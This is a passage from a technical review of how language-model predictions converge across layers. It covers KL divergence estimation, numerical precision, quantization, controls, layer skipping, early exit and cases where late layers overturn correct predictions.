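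For one position, the exact sum makes this unnecessary. But the number of possible texts is infinite, so researchers who want the divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts have to sample. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the variance by a standard method called Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. They still sample texts from p, but at each position they use the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of the log ratio for the token that happened to come next:

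estimate = average over sampled texts of Σ KL( p(next token | text so far) ‖ q(next token | text so far) ).

The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is at most that of the ordinary Monte Carlo estimate. It needs little extra computation because the models already produce a full distribution at every position.

Amini and colleagues tested the new estimate by measuring the divergence between a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning to write positive movie reviews. They used 512 prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The divergence was 6.76. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the ordinary estimate and 0.11 for the new one, so the new method roughly halved the variance. A popular alternative, proposed by Schulman in 2020, adds a correction that keeps every estimate from being negative, but its estimates were much less accurate,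 with an average of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. The correction becomes enormous on texts that are much more likely under the original model than under the fine-tuned one, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability.

A convergence curve can have the same form as the new estimate. If the full model generates the texts, summing a layer's exact divergences over each text estimates how far the model's distribution over texts is from that of a model that always stops at that layer. The sum doesn't estimate this distance if people wrote the texts.

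### Rounding inside the network

Computers store numbers with limited precision. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, while the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 keep 10 and 7. Between 16 and 32, neighboring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so two BF16 logits in that range can't differ by 0.05.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware and the number of inputs processed at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models in 12 hardware and batch configurations, always choosing the most probable token. In one BF16 example, one run gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while another gave them 46.64 and 46.65 percent. The log ratio of the two probabilities changed by 0.125, so a single rounding step in one logit could have caused the difference. The divergence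 between these predictions is only about 0.002 nats, but the top token changed and the two texts differed from that point on.

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) tracked such errors through the layers by comparing 16-bit runs with an FP32 run on the same text. In Qwen3-14B, the error in the state grew roughly exponentially with depth. Most of it came from rounding results to 16 bits between operations, because the arithmetic inside most operations already uses FP32. The researchers also varied the number of binary digits from 3 to 22 and counted how many answers to 200 medical questions changed. Few changed until the error passed a threshold, after which the number rose steeply. At high precision, many of the changes were on questions where the model had wavered between options.

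In an ordinary convergence curve, the intermediate and final predictions come from the same run, so an error made before the decoded layer affects both. The full error appears only if the final prediction comes from another run, machine or program. *Relax* (2026) compared two programs running Qwen3-4B and found that their log probabilities differed by 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. If every logit had an independent error of the larger size, the noise floor would be only about 0.0001 nats.

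The decoding step also adds rounding error. *Surrogate Fidelity* ran its models in BF16 and computed the difference between the positive and negative logits in two equivalent ways. In its smallest model, the results differed by at most 0.096. In a choice between two tokens, an error of that size adds at most about 0.001 nats, so rounding in the decoding step is unlikely to matter at the study's closeness threshold of 0.1 nats.

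### Rounding in the divergence itself

Rounding error can distort the computed divergence even when the predictions are accurate. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL divergence is of order δ², but the usual formula adds positive and negative terms of order δ or larger. These terms nearly cancel, but their rounding errors remain. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* that the result is mostly noise once the true divergence falls to about the floating-point format's relative rounding error, which is 0.00000006 for FP32 and 0.0005 for FP16. The same rule gives about 0.004 for BF16.

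They tested PyTorch, the software library that many interpretability studies use, on 8.5 million inputs with known correct answers. For distributions described by a few parameters, such as the normal distribution, over 85 percent of FP32 results were off by at least 1 percent when the true divergence was near 10⁻⁷. At still smaller divergences, about 30 percent of results were negative. Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, does not correct the inaccurate positive values.

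PyTorch's function for comparing lists of probabilities has a similar problem. Running it in 64-bit precision nearly eliminates the errors it introduces, but can't recover digits lost when an earlier step rounded the log probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a formula that starts from the logits.

FP32 is precise enough for a convergence threshold of 0.1 nats. FP16 and BF16 are risky for claims that a late layer is within 0.001 nats of the output. Divergences in circuit research can be even smaller. Méloux and colleagues report one of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, about ten times the relative rounding error of FP32. Yang and colleagues found that rounding errors affected 19 to 59 percent of the connection scores in their tests of GPT-2 circuits.

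### Quantized models

Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. It changes the predictions by much more than a switch between 16-bit formats does. The documentation page llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, from a widely used program for running language models, reports measurements for Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text:

| Comparison | Mean KL divergence | Same top token | Change in the actual next token's probability (1st and 99th percentiles, in points) |
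|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 and FP16 | 0.000025 | 99.7% | −0.4 and +0.4 |
| FP16 and 8-bit | 0.0014 | 97.7% | −3.7 and +3.5 |
| FP16 and 6-bit | 0.0055 | 96.0% | −6.8 and +6.4 |
| FP16 and 4-bit | 0.031 | 91.9% | −19.6 and +12.1 |
| FP16 and 2-bit | 0.445 | 71.1% | −87.2 and +25.9 |

In the first row, at least 10 percent of the individual divergences were negative, which can only be numerical error. The page also compares the FP16 model with its own logits after rounding them for storage. This divergence was 0.00055, over 20 times the divergence between BF16 and FP16. The page attributes this entirely to the rounding, but the BF16 comparison also used a saved file of logits, so the different hardware and software version may have contributed.

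The last column helps separate noise from damage. Noise should raise the next token's probability about as often as it lowers it, and the changes are nearly symmetric down to 6 bits. At 2 bits, large losses far exceed large gains, so the model has become worse.

Quantization makes a convergence curve end above zero only if the layer and the final prediction come from different versions of the model. A 4-bit model's layers converge to that model's own output, so its logit-lens curve still ends at zero. If those layers were compared with the original model's output instead, the curve for Llama 3 8B would end at about 0.03.

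The noise-floor formula predicts larger divergences where the original model is uncertain, but measurements only partly agree. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compared divergence with uncertainty token by token and found the expected pattern in ProtGPT2, but in ProteinGLM the divergences were largest where the model was most confident. In a language model reduced to 3 bits, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the largest divergences at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and hardly any change at the tokens that carry out a calculation. Quantization error therefore can't be treated as equal, independent noise on every logit.

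Comparisons of divergence also need a margin for error. *SHq* (2026), a study of quantization methods, got identical results when it repeated a measurement on the same type of graphics processor, but slightly different results on another type. One of the methods it compared produced different weights when the order of addition changed. The study therefore doesn't interpret differences in KL divergence below about 3 percent.

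A difference can exceed this margin and still not show which model is better. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) measured 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model. Across all 28, the rank correlation between divergence and benchmark score was −0.72, but it was zero among the 17 versions with divergences up to 0.064. They chose that cutoff because the correlation below it was not significant, so the lack of correlation there is partly a result of the choice. Among those 17, divergence still had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers, but the changes included improvements as well as mistakes.

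### Keeping only the top tokens

Saving full distributions takes a lot of space. According to llama.cpp, the final logits of Llama 3 for one standard test text fill 37 GiB, so saving logits from all 32 layers of the 8B model would take over 1 TiB. Researchers therefore sometimes save only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and many commercial services return only these.

Suppose the final prediction gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and all other tokens a combined 0.1, while a layer gives the same two tokens 0.25 and 0.2 and all others a combined 0.55. If a researcher keeps only the two tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, the predictions become identical and the divergence is zero. Keeping the remainder as a single "other" category gives a divergence of 0.45 nats. The true divergence is at least that large, because merging categories never increases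 a KL divergence.

Nikolić and colleagues found nearly the same correlation with benchmark scores when they kept 20 tokens, 60 tokens or the full vocabulary. But their models were all closely related, and the truncated versions used different text. Truncation is riskier for convergence curves because an early layer can put most of its probability on tokens outside the final output's top 20.

### Controls

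An untrained network can produce a smooth convergence curve. Suppose each of its L layers adds an independent random vector of the same length. The state after layer l contains l of the L vectors in the final state, so the two states have a cosine similarity of about √(l/L). If the unembedding is also random and the vocabulary is large, the divergence is proportional to 1 − √(l/L). It falls to half its maximum a quarter of the way through the network and to 29 percent by the middle. Running the lens on an untrained copy therefore shows how much of a curve's shape comes from the residual stream alone. Comparing the two curves' shapes is more informative than comparing their absolute values, because an untrained network's predictions are usually close to uniform.

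Shuffling the inputs tests how much of the agreement between a layer's prediction and the final prediction depends on the specific input. The researcher compares each layer's prediction with the final prediction for a different input. If matched pairs diverge by 2.0 nats and mismatched pairs by 2.1, the layer's prediction contains little that is specific to its input. A stricter baseline uses the average final prediction as the guess for every input.

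*Surrogate Fidelity* studied whether two models respond alike when a sentence is deleted, and used shuffling for comparison. The median squared correlation between models was 0.451, compared with 0.175 after shuffling and at least 0.913 when the paper resampled the data. With tens of thousands of deletions, unrelated values would have a squared correlation close to zero, so the shuffled data must have kept some common structure. This makes 0.175 a fairer baseline than zero.

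The same study checked whether the agreement was specific to the direction that separates the two answers. With a random direction of the same length, agreement between models still rose late, but it ended at 0.11 instead of about 0.40. With directions between random pairs of tokens, agreement fell with depth. A single random control might therefore have given a misleading baseline.

A control also has to use the same measure as the result it supports. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* compared states for the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", to test whether word order alone could explain the distances between states. The study didn't calculate KL divergence for these sentences, so it didn't test whether word order could also explain its results on predictions.

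Training a lens again with a different random seed measures the noise from training. If the two lenses' logit errors are independent and have equal variance, the difference between them has twice that variance, so half the divergence between the lenses' predictions estimates the floor that each lens adds. This estimate misses errors that both lenses share, such as those due to the limits of an affine map. Published convergence studies seem to rarely, if ever, use a second lens, an untrained network or constant predictions as controls.

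Researchers can also add noise on purpose. Small changes to the input, such as a typing error, show whether a settling depth depends on accidental details. Noise added to a layer's state shows how sensitive the later layers are, but its strength has to be chosen carefully. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that a random vector does less damage than a meaningful change of the same length. It therefore adjusts the random vector until both change the output by the same average Jensen-Shannon divergence.

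*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of several models. All of them kept their original accuracy while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy fell sooner on mathematics and programming than on finding information in a long text. This roughly indicates how small a divergence must be to leave accuracy unchanged, though the noise affected the whole network and a layer's readout error may have different effects.

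### Slow declines and plateaus

A curve that approaches zero slowly may look like gradual refinement of the prediction when only the readout is improving. Suppose that layer 20 already holds the kettle prediction and that later layers only move it into the format the unembedding reads. If the standard deviation of the readout's logit errors shrinks from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 over the next layers, the expected divergence falls from about 0.24 to 0.14, 0.06, 0.015 and 0 nats, even though the prediction stays the same.

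Decoding the same states with another readout can expose bias from the readout. On BLOOM, Belrose and colleagues found much lower perplexity with the tuned lens than with the logit lens, whether or not the readout included the network's last layer. Because the states were the same, the difference came from the decoding. The lower curve doesn't necessarily measure convergence more accurately, because the tuned lens's learned translator can do some of the later layers' computation itself.

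A plateau above zero is also ambiguous. If a curve levels off at 0.03 nats on predictions like the kettle example, logit errors with a standard deviation of 0.35 would be enough to explain it. Plotting the plateau separately for confident and uncertain final predictions can test this explanation because, by the noise-floor formula, independent noise should leave almost no divergence where one token has nearly all the probability. If the plateau is just as high for confident predictions, independent noise of equal size on every logit is a poor explanation. The cause could instead be a systematic readout error, a mismatch between two versions of the model, or computation that the later layers have yet to do. Retraining the lens and decoding both predictions from the same high-precision run can help rule out the first two.

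## Whether late layers matter after predictions converge

A convergence curve that nears zero well before the last layer seems to show that the remaining layers do little. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. By layer k, the layer-wise prediction is close to the final one.
2. When the two predictions are close, the network has finished the computation that its output needs.
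3. The layers after k therefore add little, and a system could skip them.

The first premise depends on what counts as close enough. Even a small average divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer written by the full network. A typical answer would then be about 22,000 times less likely under a network that always stopped at layer k than under the full network. Similarly, if a layer's top token matches the final one at 99 percent of positions, and the mismatches are independent, the two agree throughout a 200-token answer only 13 percent of the time. Many mismatches would be harmless changes of wording, but one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong.

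The second premise is less certain. Even if the curve is flat at one position, the later layers may still be computing something that later positions use, and more decoding won't reveal it. Researchers have to remove those layers to find out what they contribute.

### Removing one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 80 layers. Unless they note otherwise, their results come from ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They ran each problem normally, then again with one layer, s, adding nothing to the stream. For every later layer l, they compared what it added in the two runs:

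relative change = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖.

Here u(l) is the vector that layer l adds in the normal run, and u′(l) is the vector it adds when layer s is missing. A layer that normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) without layer s has a relative change of 0.2. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed. For both measures, they kept the largest value over all positions and problems, because some late layers might matter only rarely.

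Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. Late layers therefore still affect the output, but mostly without building on one another.

To isolate the effect on future tokens, Csordás and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment in which they skipped a layer only up to a random position and measured only what happened after it. Layers in the second half now had almost no effect on what other layers added, apart from a few at the very top. Second-half layers also affected later predictions much less than first-half layers did.

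The shift comes at about the depth where the logit lens's divergence starts to fall and its top-5 overlap starts to rise. At the same depth, each layer's contribution shrinks relative to the residual stream, most sharply for attention, and it grows again only in the last few layers. The cosine between contribution and stream changes from mostly negative to positive, which suggests that layers stop erasing what is already in the stream and start strengthening it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the output distribution for the current token.

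A late change can move the output as much as an early one, even when it is too small to disturb the layers that follow. This may be because late layers write mainly in directions that affect the unembedding's output but not the other layers.

### Refining is not the same as being redundant

The prediction converges in the second half of this model, so those layers matter for the current token, as expected. Their effect on later tokens, however, seems dispensable.

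Refining a prediction can change the output a good deal, even when the top guess stays the same. In the kettle example, one layer's top guess was already right, but that layer gave "floor" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.09, so sampling from it would produce "floor" more than three times as often. The output would be worse without a later layer to correct this, even though that layer produces nothing for other layers to reuse.

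Csordás and colleagues call it surprising, and seemingly wasteful, that models use half their layers to match a distribution when most tasks depend only on the top few tokens. A better-designed network might do the same refining in fewer layers, but the existing one still needs the layers it has. They also found that deeper models scored higher on a public leaderboard of 132 base models, even after accounting for width.

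### What ten problems can support

Adding problems can't lower a maximum, so ten problems are enough to show that late layers sometimes matter a lot for the current output. They don't show that late layers matter as much as early ones on a typical token, because a single unusual token can set the maximum.

The finding that late layers don't matter for future tokens is harder to establish, because a small sample can miss exceptions. If a late layer mattered for later tokens in one out of ten problems, a random sample of ten would include none of those problems 35 percent of the time. The pattern recurred in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but those tests also used GSM8K.

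Qwen 3 32B's late layers also had little effect on future predictions, but its early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous positions. The model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40 of 64, so its second half did more than refine predictions.

### Skipping a block of layers

These experiments removed one layer at a time, so we can't use them to predict what happens when a system skips a third of the network at once. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by skipping the last 10 of its 32 layers for every prompt token except the last. That token and every generated token went through the whole network.

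In the layers that prompt tokens skip, generated tokens still have to attend to them. Attention reads each earlier position through a key vector and a value vector, so He and colleagues computed these for the skipped layers from the state at which each prompt token had stopped. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 79.7 to 77.3 percent. With ShortGPT, which removes a quarter of the layers for all tokens, it fell to 0.4 percent.

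These results on full benchmarks are good evidence for the split that Csordás and colleagues found. The comparison with ShortGPT is harder to interpret because ShortGPT skips layers whose input and output states are similar, and these need not be the last layers. The two methods may therefore differ in which layers they skip as well as when they skip them.

The same ShortGPT model still scored 65.8 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 68.3 for the full model. A researcher who tested only MMLU would have concluded that a quarter of the network was redundant. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models often keep over 80 percent of their accuracy on classification tasks after losing 20 to 25 percent of their layers, but this doesn't consistently hold for tasks like GSM8K. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looked at questions that a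 model could answer both freely and from a list of options. After parts of the model were removed, it often could still pick the right option but could no longer answer freely. To pick correctly, a model only has to rank the right option above the few others, which it can do even with large errors in the rest of the distribution.

Even when processing the prompt, a model sometimes needs its late layers. Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, ran the prompt exactly up to a chosen layer, then used linear maps fitted by regression to predict the input of each layer above it. This caused errors that did not show up in the loss averaged over all tokens. When they placed a number in a long text and asked the model for it, an early version of the method got the last digit wrong. Running the digit tokens through every layer fixed this.

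With the same layers skipped on Qwen3-8B, the fitted maps scored 49.6 points higher on such retrieval tests than POP's method, which reuses the early state unchanged. The upper layers change the prompt's states in ways that later tokens use, but a linear map can predict much of the change. But the harm doesn't come only from late layers. In Johnston and Smith's tests on a 64-layer model, for example, the approximation began at layer 16.

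### Whether harder problems use more layers

Layers that add little on average might still be needed for hard inputs. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on future positions. Using 20 examples per difficulty level, they found that the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports no increase in effective depth with task difficulty, and none in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

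*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* partly contradicts these results. The study tested pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relationships, using 100 stories for each number of relationships. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model must work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The answer is always a single token from a list of 14 relations, so the model must reach it in one pass through its layers.

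With the logit lens, family words had a high probability from about two thirds of the way through each network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In four of the larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

The lens's bias largely cancels in this comparison, but a network that ran the same computation on every input could also produce the pattern. If each layer strengthens the answer a little, an answer with weaker support needs more layers to become the top prediction. The models were less accurate on the long stories, so the answers there may have had weaker support.

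The study also tested where information travels. It changed one relationship in a story, then copied a single state from the original story's run into the altered run. If this restored the original answer, the copied state carried the missing information. In longer stories, the pretrained models generally passed information to later positions at earlier layers. They used more depth by starting sooner, not by using the last layers, which is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' findings.

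Fine-tuning changed this. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating all the weights or making only small, restricted changes to the attention weights. With full training, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, and the models moved information between positions over much more of their depth. With restricted training, the depth at which answers became decodable hardly depended on story length.

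The fully trained models also lost their general ability to model language. The study suggests that a network that must keep this ability has fewer layers to spare for reasoning. If so, the fixed use of depth in pretrained models may come from the range of text they have to predict rather than from a limit of the architecture.

The study attributes its disagreement with earlier work to that work's looser definitions of difficulty and to averaging over many tokens. That is plausible, but the measures also differ. The depth score tracks effects on later positions, whereas the lens tracks one answer at one position, so both results could be right.

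### Early exit as a test of convergence

With early exit, a system stops at an intermediate layer and uses that layer's prediction as its output. This is a stricter test of convergence than a curve, because any error becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and later tokens are computed without the states that the skipped layers would have produced. The system also needs a rule for stopping that works without access to the final prediction. Researchers set that problem aside by using an oracle, a stopping rule that has access to the final prediction.

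In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) used a T5 model, which reads text with one stack of layers and writes with another stack of eight. Their oracle stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final one. On news summaries, it used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers. Its summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written ones, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

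For the skipped layers, they copied the state from the exit layer and let each layer compute its own keys and values from it, much as POP does for prompts. When they instead copied the keys and values directly, the score dropped to 23.02. A practical stopping rule based on the gap between the two highest probabilities made generation up to about three times as fast. They also calibrated the stopping threshold so that, with 95 percent confidence, the average difference from the full model's text stayed within a chosen limit.

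However, Schuster and colleagues had trained this network for early exit by applying a loss at every layer, with the eighth layer's loss weighted eight times as heavily as the first's. This trains each layer to hold a usable prediction in the format the output step takes as input. The 1.53-layer result therefore shows what a network can learn to do, but it is weak evidence of when an ordinary network converges.

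Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models without such training, on 100 questions per benchmark. Their oracle stopped when the cosine similarity between a layer's logits and the final ones passed a threshold. For each model, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most five points of accuracy:

| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
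|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Most of the models newer than Llama 2 could skip less than 1 percent of their layers. Training seems to be part of the reason. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final one as training went on, and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B approached its final logits later than the base version did.

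These figures are probably not an upper limit on what early exit can save, although Wei and colleagues present them as one. Cosine similarity can be low even when two sets of logits give the same prediction, and the method uses one threshold for every token. The oracle of Schuster and colleagues, which only requires the top token to match, would stop earlier on many tokens. The method also applies the output step directly to each layer, so a layer that represents information in a different format fails regardless of what it contains. The results are better evidence that ordinary networks are unsuited to early exit without modification than that their late layers are irreplaceable. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning or additional output heads can improve early exit.

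Their results also show that a layer's similarity to the final layer poorly predicts how many layers a system can skip. They give each model a suitability score that combines each layer's similarity to the final one with the share of layers that exiting there would skip. Llama2-7B scores 0.52 and Qwen3-8B scores 0.51, but Llama2-7B could skip 47 times as many layers on MMLU.

### Comparing architectures by their curves

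Some researchers use convergence curves to argue that one design needs less depth than another. *Lngram*, a May 2026 paper, makes this argument for a memory module placed at two points in a 24-layer language model. The module converts states into discrete codes, uses the latest two or three codes to look up a vector in a table, and adds the result to the stream.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, the earlier module that the idea comes from. An ordinary network may need several layers to recognize a fixed phrase such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", but a lookup table can do it in one step, which frees those layers for other work. Like Lngram, Engram lowered the logit-lens curve. Both papers interpret this as greater effective depth, with information relevant to the prediction available in earlier layers.

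Better alignment with the output step would also lower the curve. The module adds its vectors to the same stream that the unembedding reads, so training can shape the table's entries to raise the logits of likely next words directly. The comparison model might hold the same information at the same layer, but in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* finds that answers become decodable at markedly different depths in model families with similar designs, and suggests that training puts different pressure on the stream to stay aligned with the output.

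Both memory papers also provide evidence from CKA, which compares two sets of states by which inputs each set represents as similar. Layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of its comparison model, and several middle layers of the Lngram model matched layers two or three deeper. A simple rotation of the states can't explain these matches, because rotation doesn't change CKA. But if the memory module adds a strong signal about the next word, the model's states may resemble deeper ones even when the harder computation is no further along.

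The Lngram researchers also trained a version with 23 layers. It averaged 52.1 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for the 24-layer comparison model and 52.9 for the 24-layer Lngram model. The experiment lacks a 23-layer comparison model. If that model also scored less than a point below its 24-layer version, the 24th layer contributed little to begin with, and the memory module did not have to replace it. MMLU, one of the five benchmarks, adds almost no information because all the models scored between 23 and 26 percent, and guessing gives 25.

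Results can also vary between training runs. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *V-LUMEN*, repeated the comparison for a visual memory module with three runs of each model. Over layers 19 to 26, the module lowered the average JSD from the final prediction by 0.036 nats on one benchmark and 0.004 on another. On each benchmark, only two of the three runs showed a decrease, and the average difference was within one standard deviation across runs. Choi and colleagues call the effect a tendency. They had selected benchmarks on which the module improved accuracy.

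Training a tuned lens for every layer of both models would help show whether the memory model has information about the final prediction earlier or its states are just better aligned with the output layer. If the gap between the architectures disappears under the tuned lens, better alignment is the likely explanation. If the gap remains, an affine readout can recover more of the final prediction from the memory model's states. Each curve also needs its own model's average final prediction as a baseline.

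An affine map can't correct every mismatch, so a stronger test would avoid decoding. A researcher could take two inputs with different final predictions, copy the state at the last position from the first run into the second after layer l, and let the remaining layers finish. The researcher would then find the earliest layer at which the copy changes the second run's prediction to the first run's. Each model's own later layers process the state, so alignment with the unembedding can't affect the result. This layer should come earlier than in the comparison model if the memory module makes the decisive information available sooner, and at about the same depth if the module only improves alignment. The remaining layers might still need to process the copied state further, so the 23-layer comparison model would be needed as well.

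## Correct predictions that later layers overturn

A convergence curve falls to zero even when later layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers have reported such cases in image classifiers, language models and a chess network, and some conclude that the network had computed the right answer and later layers overturned it. That conclusion needs further evidence, because an early layer can be right by chance.

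### Overthinking in image classifiers

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) say in *Shallow-Deep Networks* that a network overthinks when it reaches a correct prediction before its last layer. The remaining layers then waste computation, and sometimes they turn the correct prediction into a wrong one. To measure both effects, they attached six small classifiers to image networks at points between 15 and 90 percent of the total computation. In one version, they froze the original network and trained only the added classifiers, which left the final predictions unchanged.

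On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, VGG-16 classified 59 percent of test images correctly. For another 16 percent, the final prediction was wrong but at least one added classifier was right. Kaya and colleagues call the total, 75 percent, the "cumulative accuracy", which they describe as the ideal accuracy after eliminating overthinking.

That figure counts an image as correct if any of seven guesses is right. Suppose a picture of a banana fits "banana" and "ice cream" equally well, and each of the six added classifiers picks one of the two at random. At least one of them will pick "banana" 98 percent of the time. Real classifiers in one network don't err independently, but their correct predictions on the overturned images had low confidence, with an average probability of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. The researchers also captured little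 of the apparent gain when they used a stopping rule that had no access to the right answers. Stopping VGG-16 at the first sufficiently confident classifier gave an accuracy of at most 60.4 percent, less than two points above the original.

Their experiment with a backdoored network is more convincing. An attacker had trained this network to label any image containing a small white square as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth added classifier was right 87 percent of the time, the fifth 76 percent, the sixth 38 percent and the final one 12 percent. Each figure is one classifier's accuracy over all these images, so none depends on picking the best guess for each image afterwards.

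### Language models given wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt looked for the same effect in 11 language models in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). Their prompts gave up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as labeling sentences as positive or negative, followed by a new item. In some prompts they switched the labels consistently, so that every positive sentence was labeled "negative". They used the logit lens to measure how often each layer favored the true label for the new item.

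On two-label tasks, a layer counted as right if the true label's probability was above that label's median for the dataset. A lens that overrates "positive" by the same amount on every input doesn't score any better under this rule, so a constant bias can't easily produce the effect.

In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, accuracy in the early layers was similar with correct and switched labels. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Decoding after layer 16 instead of at the end raised average accuracy with switched labels from 37.4 to 47.7 percent and lowered average accuracy with correct labels only from 65.5 to 64.0 percent.

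The gain with switched labels was 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two results are weak evidence on their own. In Llama2-7B, however, layer 19 did better than the full model on all 14 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, a given layer would do this about once in 16,000 tries, and the chance that any of the 32 layers would do it is at most one in 512.

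Halawi and colleagues also looked for the cause. In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention heads raised accuracy with switched labels to 47.6 percent, while zeroing only the late feed-forward blocks left it at 38.0 percent. They used a separate toy task, to avoid fitting the choice to the test data, to select five heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Removing these heads, about 1 percent of the total, closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and switched labels on average, with little loss on correct prompts. Removing five random heads barely helped.

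It is less clear that the late layers made a mistake. Forty consistently switched labels can reasonably count as an instruction to switch the next one too, and GPT-J increasingly chose the switched label instead of erring at random. The early layers may favor the true label only because the examples have not yet affected the prediction. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset, decoding early no longer beat chance. This fits that explanation, because only the examples could then indicate which label was correct.

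Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and also found overthinking in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two models on which the logit lens works poorly. This is a demanding test because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction.

### A lens for a chess network

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of the Leela Chess Zero network by Sandmann and colleagues (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). The network keeps one state for each of the 64 squares, and its output step, the policy head, combines these states into a probability for every legal move. The full engine uses these probabilities to guide a search through future positions, but most of the study examines the network without search.

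This network normalizes after each addition, so the standard logit lens doesn't fit it. Each layer makes two updates:

h′ = LN(α · h(l) + attention update)

h(l+1) = LN(α · h′ + feed-forward update).

The constant α is about 2.34. To decode a layer, the researchers set all later attention and feed-forward updates to zero but keep the later normalizations. The layer's state passes through two normalizations for each remaining layer and then through the policy head. Each normalization recomputes its mean and standard deviation from the altered state and applies its learned scale but not its learned shift.

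Without the updates, α has no effect because normalization removes any overall factor, but the learned scales still matter. After five of the 15 layers, 20 normalizations remain. An entry with a scale of 1.1 in all of them would grow about 6.7-fold relative to entries with a scale of 1. Leaving out the shifts is a more arbitrary choice, but keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The lens has no trained parts, so its predictions aren't trained to match the final one.

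The researchers measured playing strength by having the decoded layers play one another, with each layer always choosing its top move. Each pair played 400 games. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76 percent. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Decoded after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
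| Layer 8 | 1,030 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises at almost every layer, but the last three layers contribute 60 percent of the total gain. The predictions behind these ratings don't converge smoothly. As described earlier, their entropy is nearly constant and their rank correlation rises late. The median Jensen-Shannon divergence also stays high until about layer 12.

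In GPT-2, by contrast, the rank correlation with the final output rises almost linearly across layers, but GPT-2's much larger vocabulary makes the comparison hard to interpret. The researchers also acknowledge that the chess network and GPT-2 apply normalization in different places, so the contrast may come from the architecture rather than from chess.

### The forgotten puzzles

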